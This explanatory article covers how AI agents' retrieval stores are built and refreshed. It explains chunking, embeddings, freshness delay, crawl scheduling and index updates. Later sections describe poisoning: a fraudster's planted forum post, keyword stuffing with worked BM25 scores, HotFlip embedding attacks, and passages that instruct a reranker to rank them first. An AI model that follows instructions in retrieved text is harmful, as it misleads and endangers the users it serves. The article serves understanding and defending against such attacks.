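# Freshness and Poisoning in the Retrieval Stores of AI Agents

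## What a retrieval store is and how an agent uses it

A retrieval store is a searchable collection of text from which an AI agent fetches passages while it works. The agent is a program built around a language model, which is software that produces text in response to text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that keeps state between turns, carries out plans towards a goal, and changes its surroundings through tools. One of those tools is often a function that searches the store.

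Language models need such stores because their knowledge stops when training ends. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of questions a model cannot answer from training alone, such as those about a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news. Developers could train the model further on the new material, but that requires access to the model's internal parameters, which many vendors withhold, and it can damage abilities the model already had. Looking the material up, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), avoids both problems. Its main advantage, according to *DenialRAG* (2026), is that people can change the collection without changing the model, which suits facts and policies that change more often than developers retrain the model.

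Being able to update the store quickly also creates a security problem. When a company corrects a page, its agent can use the correction a few minutes later. In principle, anyone else who can add text to the collection can change what the agent reads just as quickly.

### One question, from query to answer

In an invented example, a company sells a file-sharing program and runs a support agent for its customers. The agent can search the official manual, a public forum where users help one another, and its own notes on earlier support cases. A customer writes that a colleague cannot open their shared folder from home, and asks what to change.

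Before any question arrives, software cuts each document into chunks, which are passages short enough to store and return as single entries. According to OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, its service makes 800-token chunks by default (a token is a word or part of a word), and each chunk repeats the last 400 tokens of the one before. A manual page of 4,000 tokens therefore becomes nine chunks, and most of its sentences appear in two of them. Cutting at a fixed length is fast and predictable, but as Tang and colleagues point out, it can split a thought between chunks. A warning may then end up in a different chunk from the instruction it qualifies.

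A model separate from the one that will write the answer turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. In an example from OpenAI, the query "When did we go to the moon?" has an embedding similarity of 65% with a sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969, which shares no words with it, but only 28% with a sentence about eating a moon cake, which shares more. The software then puts the embeddings into an index, a data structure that lets it find matching entries without scanning the whole store. Other indexes use term matching, which compares the words or strings in a query with those in the stored text without interpreting their meaning. Many systems use both kinds of index.

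In the older kind of system, the customer's question would go straight to the search software, once, and the results would go to the model. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this fixed sequence with retrieval in an agent, where the model decides what to search for, how many queries to send and whether the results suffice. The support agent might search for "remote access settings shared folder" instead of using the customer's phrasing. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that works this way, with retrieval as a tool that the agent calls when its reasoning requires it.

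The search software embeds the query and compares it with the stored chunks. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes as

$$\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{e}_i) = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{e}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{q} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{e}_i \rVert}$$

where **q** is the embedding of the query and **e**ᵢ that of the *i*-th chunk. The value is higher the more nearly the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The software returns the *k* chunks with the highest scores, the top-k. This number is small. An agent in *PARSER* (2026) gets three chunks per search and may then search again or answer, within a limit of 16 turns. OpenAI's service returns up to ten by default and fifty at most. A chunk that misses the cut has no influence on that search, however accurate it is, and a chunk that makes the cut may have pushed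 a better one out.

The returned chunks then enter the model's context, which is the text the model reads to produce its next output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives a typical template, which starts with an instruction to answer only from the supplied material, then lists the numbered chunks with their sources, and ends with the user's question. Some systems instead write the results to a file, which the model must open with another command. In both cases, the search software only scored the chunks against a query, but the language model interprets them and may follow a sentence inside one as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection.

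*DenialRAG* compresses the sequence into one line:

$$a = G(q, R_k(q, K))$$

Here *K* is the stored collection, *R* is the search software that picks *k* passages for the query *q*, and *G* is the model that generates the answer *a*. An agent may repeat this process several times before it replies.

An agent may also act on what it retrieves. The support agent could tell the customer which setting to change or, if the company has given it the right tool, change the setting itself. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) examines agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, where the retrieved text helps determine which line of attack the agent tries first and whether it persists or gives up. A bad passage can therefore lead to a bad action without anyone reading an answer first.

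### Who can write to a store, and how soon a search finds it

The three collections in the support example differ in who can put text into them and in how long new text waits before the agent can find it. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, give the second property a definition. Freshness delay is the time from an item's arrival at the store to the moment a search can return it:

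$$D_f = t_{\text{visible}} - t_{\text{arrive}}$$

Freshness delay counts only the time after text arrives at the store. If the store copies its text from another source, there is also an earlier wait between a change at the source and the store's software fetching it. A store can therefore have a freshness delay of milliseconds and still be weeks out of date, because it has not yet fetched the new version.

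A curated company collection has the fewest writers. LinkedIn's collection holds help articles, learning content and product documentation. A pipeline chunks and embeds the material, labels it by product, language and date, and loads it as a new snapshot that replaces the older one in searches. New text becomes searchable when the operator runs this pipeline, so the operator controls the delay. Outsiders ordinarily cannot write to such a collection unless they get hold of an employee's account.

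A web search index is at the other extreme, because anyone can publish a page and many sites let strangers comment on existing ones. Google tells site owners that it can take a few days to a few weeks to visit a new or changed page, that repeated requests do not speed this up, and that a request does not guarantee inclusion. This delay applies to the index, but an agent that follows a search result to the live page may read the current version, including a comment posted an hour ago on a thread indexed years ago.

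Public registries of software documentation mainly serve coding agents, which need to know how the current version of a library (ready-made code that programmers build on) works. One such registry, Context7, lets anyone add a public library, even one they don't own, according to Context7's *Adding Libraries*. The text comes from the library's own repository or website, so whoever can change that source can change what the registry serves.

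According to Context7's *Keeping Libraries Fresh*, the registry checks the age of its copy of a library whenever someone requests it. It starts an update if the copy is more than 1 day old for the hundred most popular libraries, 15 days for the top thousand, 30 for the top five thousand and 45 for the rest. The request that starts the update still gets the old text. Any logged-in user can also start a refresh by hand, and a library's maintainers can shorten the delay by having one start with every change they publish.

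An agent's own memory differs from other retrieval stores because the agent writes to it. Anthropic's *Memory tool* page describes a directory of files that persist between sessions and that Claude models can create, read, update and delete. *How Claude remembers your project*, which covers Anthropic's coding agent, distinguishes instructions that people write from notes that the model writes. A new note can be available the next time the agent checks its memory, because it doesn't depend on a crawler or a scheduled refresh.

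*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) distinguishes direct writes to an agent's memory, where an explicit command determines what is stored, from inferred writes, where the model selects what to keep. Any text the agent reads during a task can prompt an inferred write, so someone with no access to the memory files may still get a sentence into them by putting it where the agent will read it. LinkedIn's agent runs less of this risk because it carries nothing from one conversation to the next except material that has gone through a versioned and evaluated release.

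### Outdated, mistaken and planted text

Suppose the file-sharing company's manual once told customers to set remote access to "password only". Intruders then began guessing passwords, so the company rewrote the page to require a second sign-in step. If the store still holds the chunk from the earlier page, that entry is stale, meaning that it was correct when the software stored it but its source has since changed. The chunk closely matches the customer's question, so the agent retrieves it and recommends the old setting. The customer follows the advice and leaves the folder open to anyone who can guess the password.

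Other text is wrong from the start, though its writer meant no harm. A forum user may confuse two versions of the program, or post a joke that the writer expects readers to recognize but a machine takes literally. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) mentions an 11-year-old Reddit joke that led Google's AI Overviews to recommend glue in pizza sauce. The joke was neither outdated nor planted to deceive a search system.

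Poisoning is deliberately placing or altering stored text to change what an agent says or does. In the support example, a fraudster posts on the forum that customers having trouble with remote access should ring the support team's new number, and gives his own. When a customer asks about remote access, the agent retrieves the post and passes on the number, and the customer rings it and reads out a password to the fraudster. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that malicious content is inserted before retrieval and can persist across queries and sessions, so one post may reach many customers.

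An outdated support phone number and a fraudulent one can look the same in the store. They differ in who supplied the text and why, and the chunk's wording may not show either.

Research on poisoning usually assumes an attacker who can add or edit text in a source but cannot change the model or the search software. In the notation above, the attacker can change *K* but not *R* or *G*. Attacks on *R* and *G* exist, but *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes the stored collection as a particularly exposed target. Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who posts a comment or edits a wiki page, as any member of the public might. This attacker cannot see the agent's instructions or reasoning, but can run ordinary searches to learn which pages keep coming up. Xu and colleagues assume a somewhat more capable attacker, who may have taken over a source that the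 store already trusts and may tune the text to suit the search software, but cannot alter the store's own records of where an item came from or whether it is visible.

Zhang and colleagues object that work on RAG poisoning generally assumes that attackers can write to the store, which is often unrealistic for proprietary or curated collections. The objection is fair, but it applies more to some of the support agent's stores than to others. The fraudster needs only a user account to poison the forum. Poisoning the manual would require a stolen staff login or a dishonest employee, while poisoning the agent's notes might require only a forum post that the agent reads and chooses to save.

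Checking new text takes time, because a person or program must establish where it came from, look for signs of manipulation and compare it with what the store already holds. A freshness target leaves less time for these checks.

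## How a store is kept up to date

The support agent keeps recommending "password only" until software detects the company's correction, processes the new text and removes the old text from search. Processing can take seconds, but detecting the change can take anywhere from seconds to months, depending on how the store gets its text.

### From a changed page to a searchable chunk

The quickest method is to have the source send a message whenever its content changes. The company's publishing system, for example, can send one each time an editor saves a page, and the refresh starts at once. If a message gets lost, however, the old text stays in the store with no sign of a problem, so an operator who relies on messages should also compare the whole store with its sources from time to time.

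If a source doesn't send messages when it changes, software can poll it, checking for changes at fixed intervals. A change made at a random time is then detected after half an interval on average, or 6 hours on a 12-hour schedule. Prajapati (2026) notes in *LiveVectorLake* that many production systems collect changes and refresh the index hourly or daily, at quiet times, because this costs less to run.

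A store that holds pages from other people's websites depends on a crawler, a program that fetches pages and returns to them later. According to Google Cloud's *Refresh web pages using automatic and manual refresh*, Agent Search revisits known pages on a best-effort basis, and refreshes a store regularly if the store receives 50 queries in 30 days. Operators can also manually request a refresh of particular pages. A rarely used store may therefore hold older text than a busy one.

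After fetching a page, software has to extract the text. *exa-d* (Yuan and Sridhar, 2026) describes how the search company Exa does this for its web index. Web pages, PDFs and pages assembled by scripts all need different treatment, and each page yields dozens of derived items, including extracted text, metadata and embeddings. It makes sense to check for changes in the extracted text rather than the raw page, where a rotating advertisement or a visitor counter would count as a change on every visit.

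Software can find out what changed by comparing hashes of the current text with those saved on the last visit. A hash is a short code of fixed length, computed from a text of any length. The same text always produces the same hash, and with a good hash function, such as SHA-256, two different texts practically never share one. Prajapati's system splits each document at blank lines but keeps tables, lists and blocks of code whole. It then hashes each chunk and compares the hashes with those saved for that document. The comparison takes less than a millisecond when the saved hashes are in memory, while a database query takes roughly 100 milliseconds.

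Before hashing, the system strips whitespace and ignores letter case so that trivial edits don't trigger an update. This can also hide a real correction. Many command-line programs treat `-r` and `-R` as different options, so if an editor fixes a command by changing only the case of that letter, the hash stays the same and the store keeps the faulty command.

How much work hashing saves also depends on where the chunks begin and end. Suppose an editor adds one sentence at the top of the 4,000-token manual page. If software cuts the page every 400 tokens into overlapping 800-token chunks, the added sentence shifts the text in all nine chunks, so they all get new hashes even though almost all the text is the same. If it cuts at paragraphs, only the first chunk changes. But if the editor inserts a whole paragraph, the later ones change position, so the software has to look for matching old hashes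 anywhere in the document. Prajapati defines a modified chunk as one with a different hash at the same position, which, taken literally, would count every paragraph below the inserted one as modified.

The embedding model then processes the new and modified chunks. Loading such a model into a graphics processor's memory can take seconds to minutes, according to Yuan and Sridhar, so Exa keeps the model loaded and passes it one group of records after another. Grouping makes better use of the hardware, but the first chunk in a group may have to wait for the rest. Exa's software compares all the derived items that should exist with those that do, then computes whatever is missing or invalid. If a job stops halfway, the next run picks up from there.

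Finally, the software inserts the new chunks into the index and retires the old ones. Prajapati's system writes to a permanent record first and then to the searchable index. If the second write fails, it flags the record for later clean-up. For a modified chunk, it deletes the old entry before inserting the new one, so a search between these two steps could find neither. Inserting first would avoid this gap, but a search could then return both versions.

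Prajapati tested the whole cycle on one laptop, using 100 synthetic documents of 5,000 to 8,000 words, each in five versions. The system reprocessed 10–15% of the content at each update, while a standard set-up that re-embeds every changed document reprocessed 85–95%. New text became searchable in under 2 seconds, compared with 2 to 4 seconds for the standard set-up and 12 to 24 hours for a system that refreshed every 12 hours. Hashing therefore saved a lot of computation but only a second or two of delay. Nearly all of the speed advantage over batches came from starting each update immediately, which the standard set-up also did. The computation saved depends on how much of each document changed, and whoever builds a synthetic collection chooses that amount. The final index held about 1,200 chunks, few enough for a laptop to compare a query with all of them, so the test shows little about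 stores with millions.

A different hash shows only that the text changed. The fraudster's edit to a forum thread and the company's correction to its manual both change the hash and go through the same steps. The cycle that Prajapati describes has no step for checking who made the change or why.

### How often to look again

Crawlers cannot revisit every page constantly, so someone has to decide how often to visit each one. In the early years of web search, the computer scientists Junghoo Cho and Hector Garcia-Molina proposed a measure called freshness. A copy's freshness is 1 while it matches the source and 0 once the source has changed. A collection's freshness is the share of its copies that are current.

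Suppose a page changes at random moments, at an average rate of λ times a day, and a crawler fetches it every *I* days. The chance that no change has happened by a time *t* after the last fetch is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Averaging this over the interval gives the share of time during which the copy is current:

$$\bar{F} = \frac{1}{I}\int_0^I e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \frac{1-e^{-\lambda I}}{\lambda I}$$

If a page changes once a day on average (λ = 1), a copy fetched daily is current about 63% of the time, because the page often changes soon after a fetch and the copy stays out of date until the next one. Hourly fetching raises the figure to 98%, and weekly fetching lowers it to 14%. If a less popular library's documentation changes once a month on average, Context7's 45-day interval keeps its copy current about 52% of the time, even if someone requests the library as soon as each interval ends.

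Freshness counts a copy that is a minute out of date the same as one that is a month out of date. Cho and Garcia-Molina therefore also used a measure called age, which is zero while the copy is current and otherwise the time since the source first changed after the copy was made. For the same page, the average age works out at a little over 3 hours with daily fetching and about 25 seconds with hourly fetching.

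Both results assume that changes come at random and independently of one another. Software documentation often changes in bursts, when a new version comes out, and then stays the same for weeks. Updating the store when the source sends a notice, or timing a visit to the release, would work better than checking at any fixed interval.

It may seem obvious that a crawler should visit pages in proportion to how often they change, but this can be a poor use of its visits. Take two pages, one that changes once a day on average and another that changes nine times a day, and a crawler that can make one visit a day in total. The formula gives these results:

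| How the crawler divides its visits | Slow page current | Fast page current | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to rate of change | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Equally | 43% | 6% | 24% |
| All to the slow page | 63% | 0% | 32% |

A copy of the fast page goes out of date in less than 3 hours on average, while a copy of the slow page lasts a whole day, so a visit to the slow page adds much more to average freshness. With so few visits available, the best policy for average freshness is never to visit the fast page. With ten visits a day, dividing them equally between the pages still gives higher average freshness than dividing them in proportion to how often each page changes (69% versus 63%).

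The average gives both pages equal weight, but they are rarely equally important. If the fast-changing page lists current service outages and most customers ask about them, the crawler should visit it more often, or the agent should fetch it live whenever a customer asks. Exa's search service lets developers set a maximum age in hours for the stored copy, and fetches the page again if its copy is older.

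Search companies publish some figures about their refresh rates, but outsiders mostly cannot check them. Brave, which runs its own web index and sells access to it for use by agents, claims more than 40 billion pages and more than 100 million page updates a day. At that rate, one pass over the whole index would take about 400 days. In an earlier description, Brave counted new and refreshed pages together. If the current figure does too, Brave revisits existing pages even less often. It presumably visits news sites far more often than average, so it must visit other pages less often. If a page changes once a month and is visited every 400 days, the formula implies that the stored copy is current less than 8% of the time.

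Exa made a far bolder claim when it launched version 2.0 of its service, that it crawls tens of billions of pages and refreshes them every minute. Refreshing even 10 billion pages a minute would mean about 170 million a second, over a hundred thousand times the rate that Brave claims. Exa's statement more plausibly means that some part of the index changes every minute. Exa is more careful on its current help page, where it gives the size of its index in October 2026 as 100 billion pages and explains that when a page is refreshed depends on its source and how often it changes.

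Perplexity, an AI search company, uses search software from Vespa. Vespa's chief executive, Bratseth, writes in *Perplexity builds AI Search at scale on Vespa.ai* that the index covers billions of web pages, stores each one as both text and embeddings, and takes updates "in real time", but he gives no rate. "Real time" can only describe the freshness delay, because a supplier of index software cannot make a crawler notice a change sooner.

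Text deleted at the source also stays in the store until the next fetch. If a site owner marks a page to be left out of search engines, Exa removes it after the next fetch. Until then, agents can still find text that its publisher has withdrawn.

### Adding text to an index that is in use

Early search systems could rebuild an index overnight and swap it in. To make new text searchable within seconds, an operator has to update the index while searches are running. How hard this is depends on the type of index.

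Term matching usually uses an inverted index, which lists the entries that contain each word, like the index at the back of a book. A new chunk may contain a hundred different words, so adding it directly would mean editing a hundred lists. Programs such as the open-source library Lucene avoid this by writing new entries into a small separate index, called a segment, and searching all the segments together. They never edit a finished segment, so they delete an entry by marking it and leaving it out of results. A background process later merges small segments into larger ones and drops the marked entries. New text becomes searchable when its segment opens, so the delay depends mostly on how often the operator opens a new one. Opening them very often produces many small segments, which slow down searches and require more merging. Vespa's software works differently and, according to Bratseth,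 can change an index efficiently while searches are reading it.

Embeddings are harder to index. Comparing a query with every stored embedding gives an exact answer but takes too long in a large store, so most indexes search only a promising part of the collection and sometimes miss a close match. Researchers measure the accuracy of a search by its recall, the share of the true *k* nearest entries that it returns. With a recall of 0.9 and *k* set to ten, a search misses one of the ten nearest entries on average.

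One common design, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each embedding to others close to it. A search starts from a fixed entry point and moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the query. The bottom layer holds every embedding, and sparser layers above it let the search cover long distances in a few steps. *Slipstream* (Yang, 2026) explains why inserting an embedding into such a graph takes a lot of computation. The software first searches for the new embedding's nearest neighbours, as if the embedding were a query. It then adds links in both directions and removes links from any neighbour that has too many. Most of the computation happens in the bottom layer, where the links are densest. If the search keeps 200 candidates and each has up to 32 links, a single insertion may need as many as 6,400 distance calculations.

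Yang's method saves work when successive items are similar. If a new item is close to the previous one, relative to the usual distance between neighbours in that region, the method starts the insertion from the candidates it found for the previous item. Otherwise, it uses the standard search. In tests on five streams of video embeddings, the fastest settings inserted 39,000 to 53,000 embeddings a second with recall above 0.95, which was 11.5 to 30.8 times the rate of the fastest competing set-up.

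The gain looks smaller in another test, in which Yang added the method's components one at a time. Standard HNSW inserted 8,200 to 26,700 embeddings a second with a recall of at least 0.994. The complete method was 1.8 to 3.6 times as fast, at 29,700 to 49,800 a second, but its recall was slightly lower, between 0.946 and 0.970. It is also unclear how much of the speedup would carry over to text, because adjacent video frames are nearly identical, whereas a crawler may fetch unrelated pages one after another. When Yang switched off the fallback, so that the method reused old candidates even after a change of scene, recall on one stream fell from 0.957 to 0.861.

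Deletion causes a different problem in a graph. A search may pass through the embedding of an old manual page to reach many others, and if software simply removes it, some of those may become hard to reach. Liu and Yu (2026), in *SPI*, describe how FreshDiskANN, a graph index for collections too large for memory, uses soft deletion. A deleted embedding stays in the graph until a periodic job removes it in a batch with others. New embeddings go into a smaller index in memory, which the software periodically merges into the one on disk. A later system, IP-DiskANN, repairs the graph at each insertion and deletion, so it doesn't need the batch job.

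Cluster indexes are easier to update. They sort embeddings into groups and record the centre of each group. A search compares the query with the centres and checks only the nearest groups, and an insertion adds the new embedding to the group with the nearest centre. But new text changes how the embeddings are distributed. If the company launches a new product, hundreds of chunks about it may land in a few groups, which grow too large and no longer match their recorded centres. A search may then check the wrong groups and miss good matches.

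*Updatable Balanced Index for Stable Streaming Similarity Search over Large-Scale Fresh Vectors* (Lai, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes how SPFresh corrects this locally. SPFresh splits a group in two when it grows beyond a maximum size. When a search opens a group that has fallen below a minimum size, SPFresh merges it with a near neighbour. After either operation, it checks whether any embeddings in the affected groups are now closer to another centre and moves those that are.

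Lai and colleagues found two weaknesses in SPFresh under heavy updating. It locks a group during a split, so new embeddings have to wait. It also detects an undersized group only when a search opens it, and splits keep producing more. In their tests, groups could hold up to 80 embeddings, and SPFresh opened 64 groups per search. A search would therefore examine over 5,000 embeddings if those groups were full, but only 640 if they held ten each.

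Their own index, UBIS, puts embeddings that arrive during a split into a small cache in memory, which searches also cover. It checks group sizes in the background. If a split would leave one part with less than 15% of the embeddings, UBIS moves these to closer groups or returns them to the larger part. The researchers tested it on vehicle trajectories (Argoverse2), image features (SIFT1M) and two sets of text embeddings, with about a million items in each. They added all the new items to an existing index and then measured recall for the ten nearest entries:

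| Dataset | FreshDiskANN recall | SPFresh recall | UBIS recall | SPFresh updates per second | UBIS updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse2 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 326 | 595 |
| SIFT1M | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 518 | 627 |
| Cohere1M | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 170 | 451 |
| GLOVE1M | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 137 | 361 |

UBIS handled 1.2 to 2.7 times as many updates as SPFresh, a larger gain than the 52% average that Lai and colleagues give in their text. It used 11% to 48% more memory. The researchers chose settings that made the systems search at similar speeds, so the recall figures are not necessarily the best each index can do. FreshDiskANN, for instance, would find more of the true neighbours if it kept a longer list of candidates, but its searches would be slower.

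These insertion rates are ample for a company's own collection. At 451 updates a second, UBIS could add about 50 nine-chunk manual pages every second. Recall matters more, because even the best of the three indexes missed a quarter of the true nearest entries on Cohere1M. A search may therefore miss the corrected manual page even though it is in the store and counts as visible by the definition of freshness delay. To the customer, this is the same as a stale answer, and refreshing more often would not help.

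Some designs make new text searchable in stages. Liu and Yu propose an index with several levels, each with its own embeddings. The deeper levels distinguish more finely between similar passages. A new document enters the first level as soon as its basic embedding is ready and reaches the deeper levels later, so each level has its own freshness delay. Before the document reaches the deeper levels, a search can find it but is more likely to confuse it with similar documents.

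### Keeping old versions

When a corrected chunk replaces an old one, an operator can delete the old one or keep it but exclude it from normal searches. Keeping it helps explain past mistakes. If a customer complains that the agent gave dangerous advice in March, the company needs to know what the store held then.

Prajapati's system has two stores. One holds only current chunks and answers ordinary queries in a median of 65 milliseconds. The other keeps every version, along with its version number, the dates it became active and was replaced, and the hash of the previous version. A query about the past takes a median of 1.2 seconds. The system first selects the chunks that were active on the chosen date, then ranks them. If it ranked first, newer versions could fill the top places, and removing them afterwards might leave nothing useful.

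All 20 historical queries in Prajapati's test returned the right version. But a historical query may still return different results from those the agent received. The live store uses HNSW, which can miss a close match, while the historical search compares the query with every chunk that was active at the time. It could therefore find a warning that the live search missed, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the agent had seen the warning and ignored it. To establish what the agent read, the company has to log the results of each search when it happens.

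The dates record when a version became active in the store, which may be weeks after the source changed. An investigator needs both dates to work out whether an answer was stale.

If an old version stays in the searchable index by mistake, the agent may retrieve it alongside its replacement. Old chunks will build up in a store that removes them only when it deletes the whole document, or that loses the record of which chunks came from which page. LinkedIn avoids this by loading a complete new snapshot, so anything missing from the snapshot drops out of search, but the operator has to prepare the whole collection before a single correction can appear.

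### Changing the embedding model

Developers sometimes replace the embedding model with a better one. This affects every entry in the store, because embeddings from different models are not comparable. One model may produce 384 numbers per chunk and another 768, and even if the lengths match, numbers in the same position have different meanings. Similarity scores between queries embedded by the new model and chunks embedded by the old one would be meaningless.

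The operator therefore has to embed the entire collection again, including text that hasn't changed for years. Comparing hashes doesn't reduce this work, because only the model has changed. If the store records only each chunk's hash, old embeddings will wrongly appear up to date, so it must also record which model produced them. Yuan and Sridhar explain that Exa's system uses the same process to fill in missing embeddings whether the model changed or the page is new. Their sample code writes the new embeddings into a separate column next to the existing data.

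The old embeddings can keep serving searches until the new set is complete, and the operator then switches queries and chunks to the new model together. Until the switch, the store needs room for both sets. At four bytes per number, a set of 100 million embeddings of 768 numbers each takes up about 307 gigabytes, not counting the index. The operator also has to embed each correction that arrives in the meantime with both models, or the store will lose recent changes at the switch.

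The switch can change the results of any search, even though the stored text is the same. A chunk that used to rank twentieth may now rank third and reach the agent. Anyone who tested which passages the agent retrieves for important questions has to repeat those tests.

### What stale text costs

How quickly a store needs to be updated depends partly on how much outdated or superseded text lowers accuracy. Prajapati cites a result from VersionRAG, a system that tracks document versions during retrieval. VersionRAG reached 90% accuracy on questions whose answer depends on the document version, compared with 58% for a baseline.

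A difference of 32 percentage points is large, but it applies to questions that researchers selected because the answers depend on the version. If 5% of an agent's questions were like this, the same difference would lower its overall accuracy by 1.6 points. The comparison also concerns telling versions apart during a search, not fetching a new version late. A store can refresh every minute and still return the wrong version if it keeps several in the same index.

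The freshness formula gives a rough estimate of how often an agent will retrieve outdated pages. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 questions the support agent answers each day depend on pages that change once a month on average. If software fetches those pages weekly, the agent will retrieve an outdated copy for about three questions a day. Daily fetching reduces this to about one question every two days, and hourly fetching to about one every seven weeks. Most of the benefit comes from moving from weekly to daily fetching.

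The estimate is probably too low for a support agent, because customers don't ask at random times. Many will write in during the hours after the company changes how remote access works, which is also when the store is most likely to hold the old page. The count also gives an outdated menu name the same weight as advice that leaves a folder open to intruders. A company might reasonably leave most of its manual on a daily schedule and set its publishing system to send a notice as soon as a security page changes.

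## How stored text is matched to a query, and how matching is gamed

The company's correction may become searchable within seconds, but the agent reads it only if it ranks in the top-k for the agent's query. The same goes for the fraudster's forum post. Search software measures how well a chunk matches the query, not whether the chunk is true.

### Term matching

The standard formula for term matching is BM25, which dates from the 1990s. Versions differ in small details, but a common one gives a chunk *d* the following score for a query *q*:

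$$\mathrm{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

The formula adds up one term for each word *t* in the query. The first factor gives more weight to rare words; *N* is the number of chunks in the store, and *n*ₜ is the number that contain *t*. The second factor depends on how often the word occurs in this chunk (*f*ₜ) and on how the chunk's length |*d*| compares with the average length *L*. The constant *k*₁ controls how quickly repeating a word stops raising the score, and *b* controls how much length matters. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives *k*₁ = 1.5 and *b* = 0.75 as common values.

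Suppose the support agent searches for "remote access password" in a store of 1,000 chunks that average 100 words. "Remote" occurs in 50 chunks, "access" in 200 and "password" in 100, so their rarity factors are 2.99, 1.61 and 2.30. Three chunks of 100 words each compete:

| Chunk | "remote" | "access" | "password" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected manual page | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8.9 |
| Helpful forum answer about signing in from home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
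| Fraudster's post | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12.5 |

Keyword matching can give a helpful answer a score of zero because its author used none of the query's words, and rank a fraudster's post first because he wrote it to match the query.

Each repetition adds less than the one before. A 100-word post that contains each of the three words once scores 6.9. With two mentions of each word it scores 9.8, with four 12.5 and with eight 14.5. The score can never reach 17.3, because the second factor always stays below *k*₁ + 1. But two mentions of each word are enough to beat the manual page, so the fraudster doesn't need a suspicious list of keywords. A 50-word post that uses each word twice scores higher still, at 11.7, because BM25 gives a word more weight in a shorter text.

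An outsider cannot compute these scores exactly because they depend on the rest of the store. Hu and colleagues' attack therefore uses only the second factor, and replaces the unknown average length with the mean of the query's length and the planted text's.

### Embeddings, combined search and rerankers

Embedding search could find the helpful answer, because "signing in from home" and "remote access" have similar meanings. It is also easy to exploit, because a text identical to the query has a similarity of 1, and a text that opens with the query and stays on the subject usually remains close to the query.

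An attacker who has a copy of the embedding model can go further with HotFlip, a technique that uses the model's internal calculations to find word substitutions that raise the text's similarity to the query, and applies them one after another. An attacker without a copy can train the attack on other embedding models. When Hu and colleagues trained their attack against a single model, it worked mainly on systems that used that model. Training it against three models made it much more effective on systems that used none of them.

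The planted text doesn't have to copy the question either. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, planted five passages for each test question and compared passages that repeated the question with passages that paraphrased it. On one set of questions, an average of 4.97 of the five paraphrased passages still reached the top 50 results, and on another set all five did. Embedding search can find text that uses different words from the query, whether the text is honest or planted. An agent that reads only three chunks, rather than 50, might have seen fewer of these passages.

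Systems that use both kinds of search have to merge two ranked lists. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the scores and uses only the positions:

$$\mathrm{score}(d)=\sum_{i}\frac{1}{60+\mathrm{rank}_i(d)}$$

A chunk that ranks first in term matching but fortieth by embedding scores 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.026. A chunk that ranks fifth in both lists scores 2/65 = 0.031, so it places higher. Fusion therefore works against text that suits only one kind of search, such as a list of keywords, but does little against text that suits both. Hu and colleagues trained their attack on both word overlap and embedding similarity. BM25, several embedding models and an open-source combined system all retrieved its texts nearly every time.

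Some systems add a reranker, a second model that rescores perhaps the best 50 results and passes on the top few. A reranker takes the query and a chunk together and estimates how well the chunk answers the query, whereas an embedding model processes each chunk on its own. Reranking is more accurate but too slow to run on a whole store.

Reranking goes beyond matching because the model interprets each passage, so a passage can rise in the ranking by sounding like a direct answer. Some systems use a general language model to order the passages. A passage could then include an instruction to rank it first, and the model might follow it. A reranker built only to produce scores can at worst misrank a passage, but that may be enough for an attacker.

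### Searching files without an index

An agent can also search without an index. Grep, a command-line program from the 1970s, reads files and prints the lines that contain a given string or fit a pattern. It reads the files during the search, so a new file is searchable as soon as someone saves it, with no need for chunking, embedding or indexing. Anyone who wants to check the file before an agent can find it must do so before saving it where the agent searches. Every search reads the whole collection, so searches take longer as the collection grows.

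Sen and colleagues compared grep with embedding search on 116 questions about long chat histories, using ten combinations of a language model and an agent program. When the results went straight into the model's context, grep was more accurate in all ten, by 1.7 to 23.3 percentage points. When the software wrote the results to a file that the model had to open, embedding search was more accurate in five of the ten. With grep, the accuracy of GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex program fell from 93.1% when the results were in context to 55.2% when they were in a file.

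These results favour grep less than they seem to. Many of the answers are exact dates or numbers that appear word for word in the history, which suits string search. The researchers' own agent program, which accounts for half of the combinations, also starts by giving the model 15 results from embedding search, so its grep scores may not reflect grep alone. Some scores were also very different in a second experiment, under what appears to be the same condition. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 76.7% with grep in the first experiment and 94.0% in the second. For Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's command-line program, grep did better in the first experiment and embedding search did better in the second.

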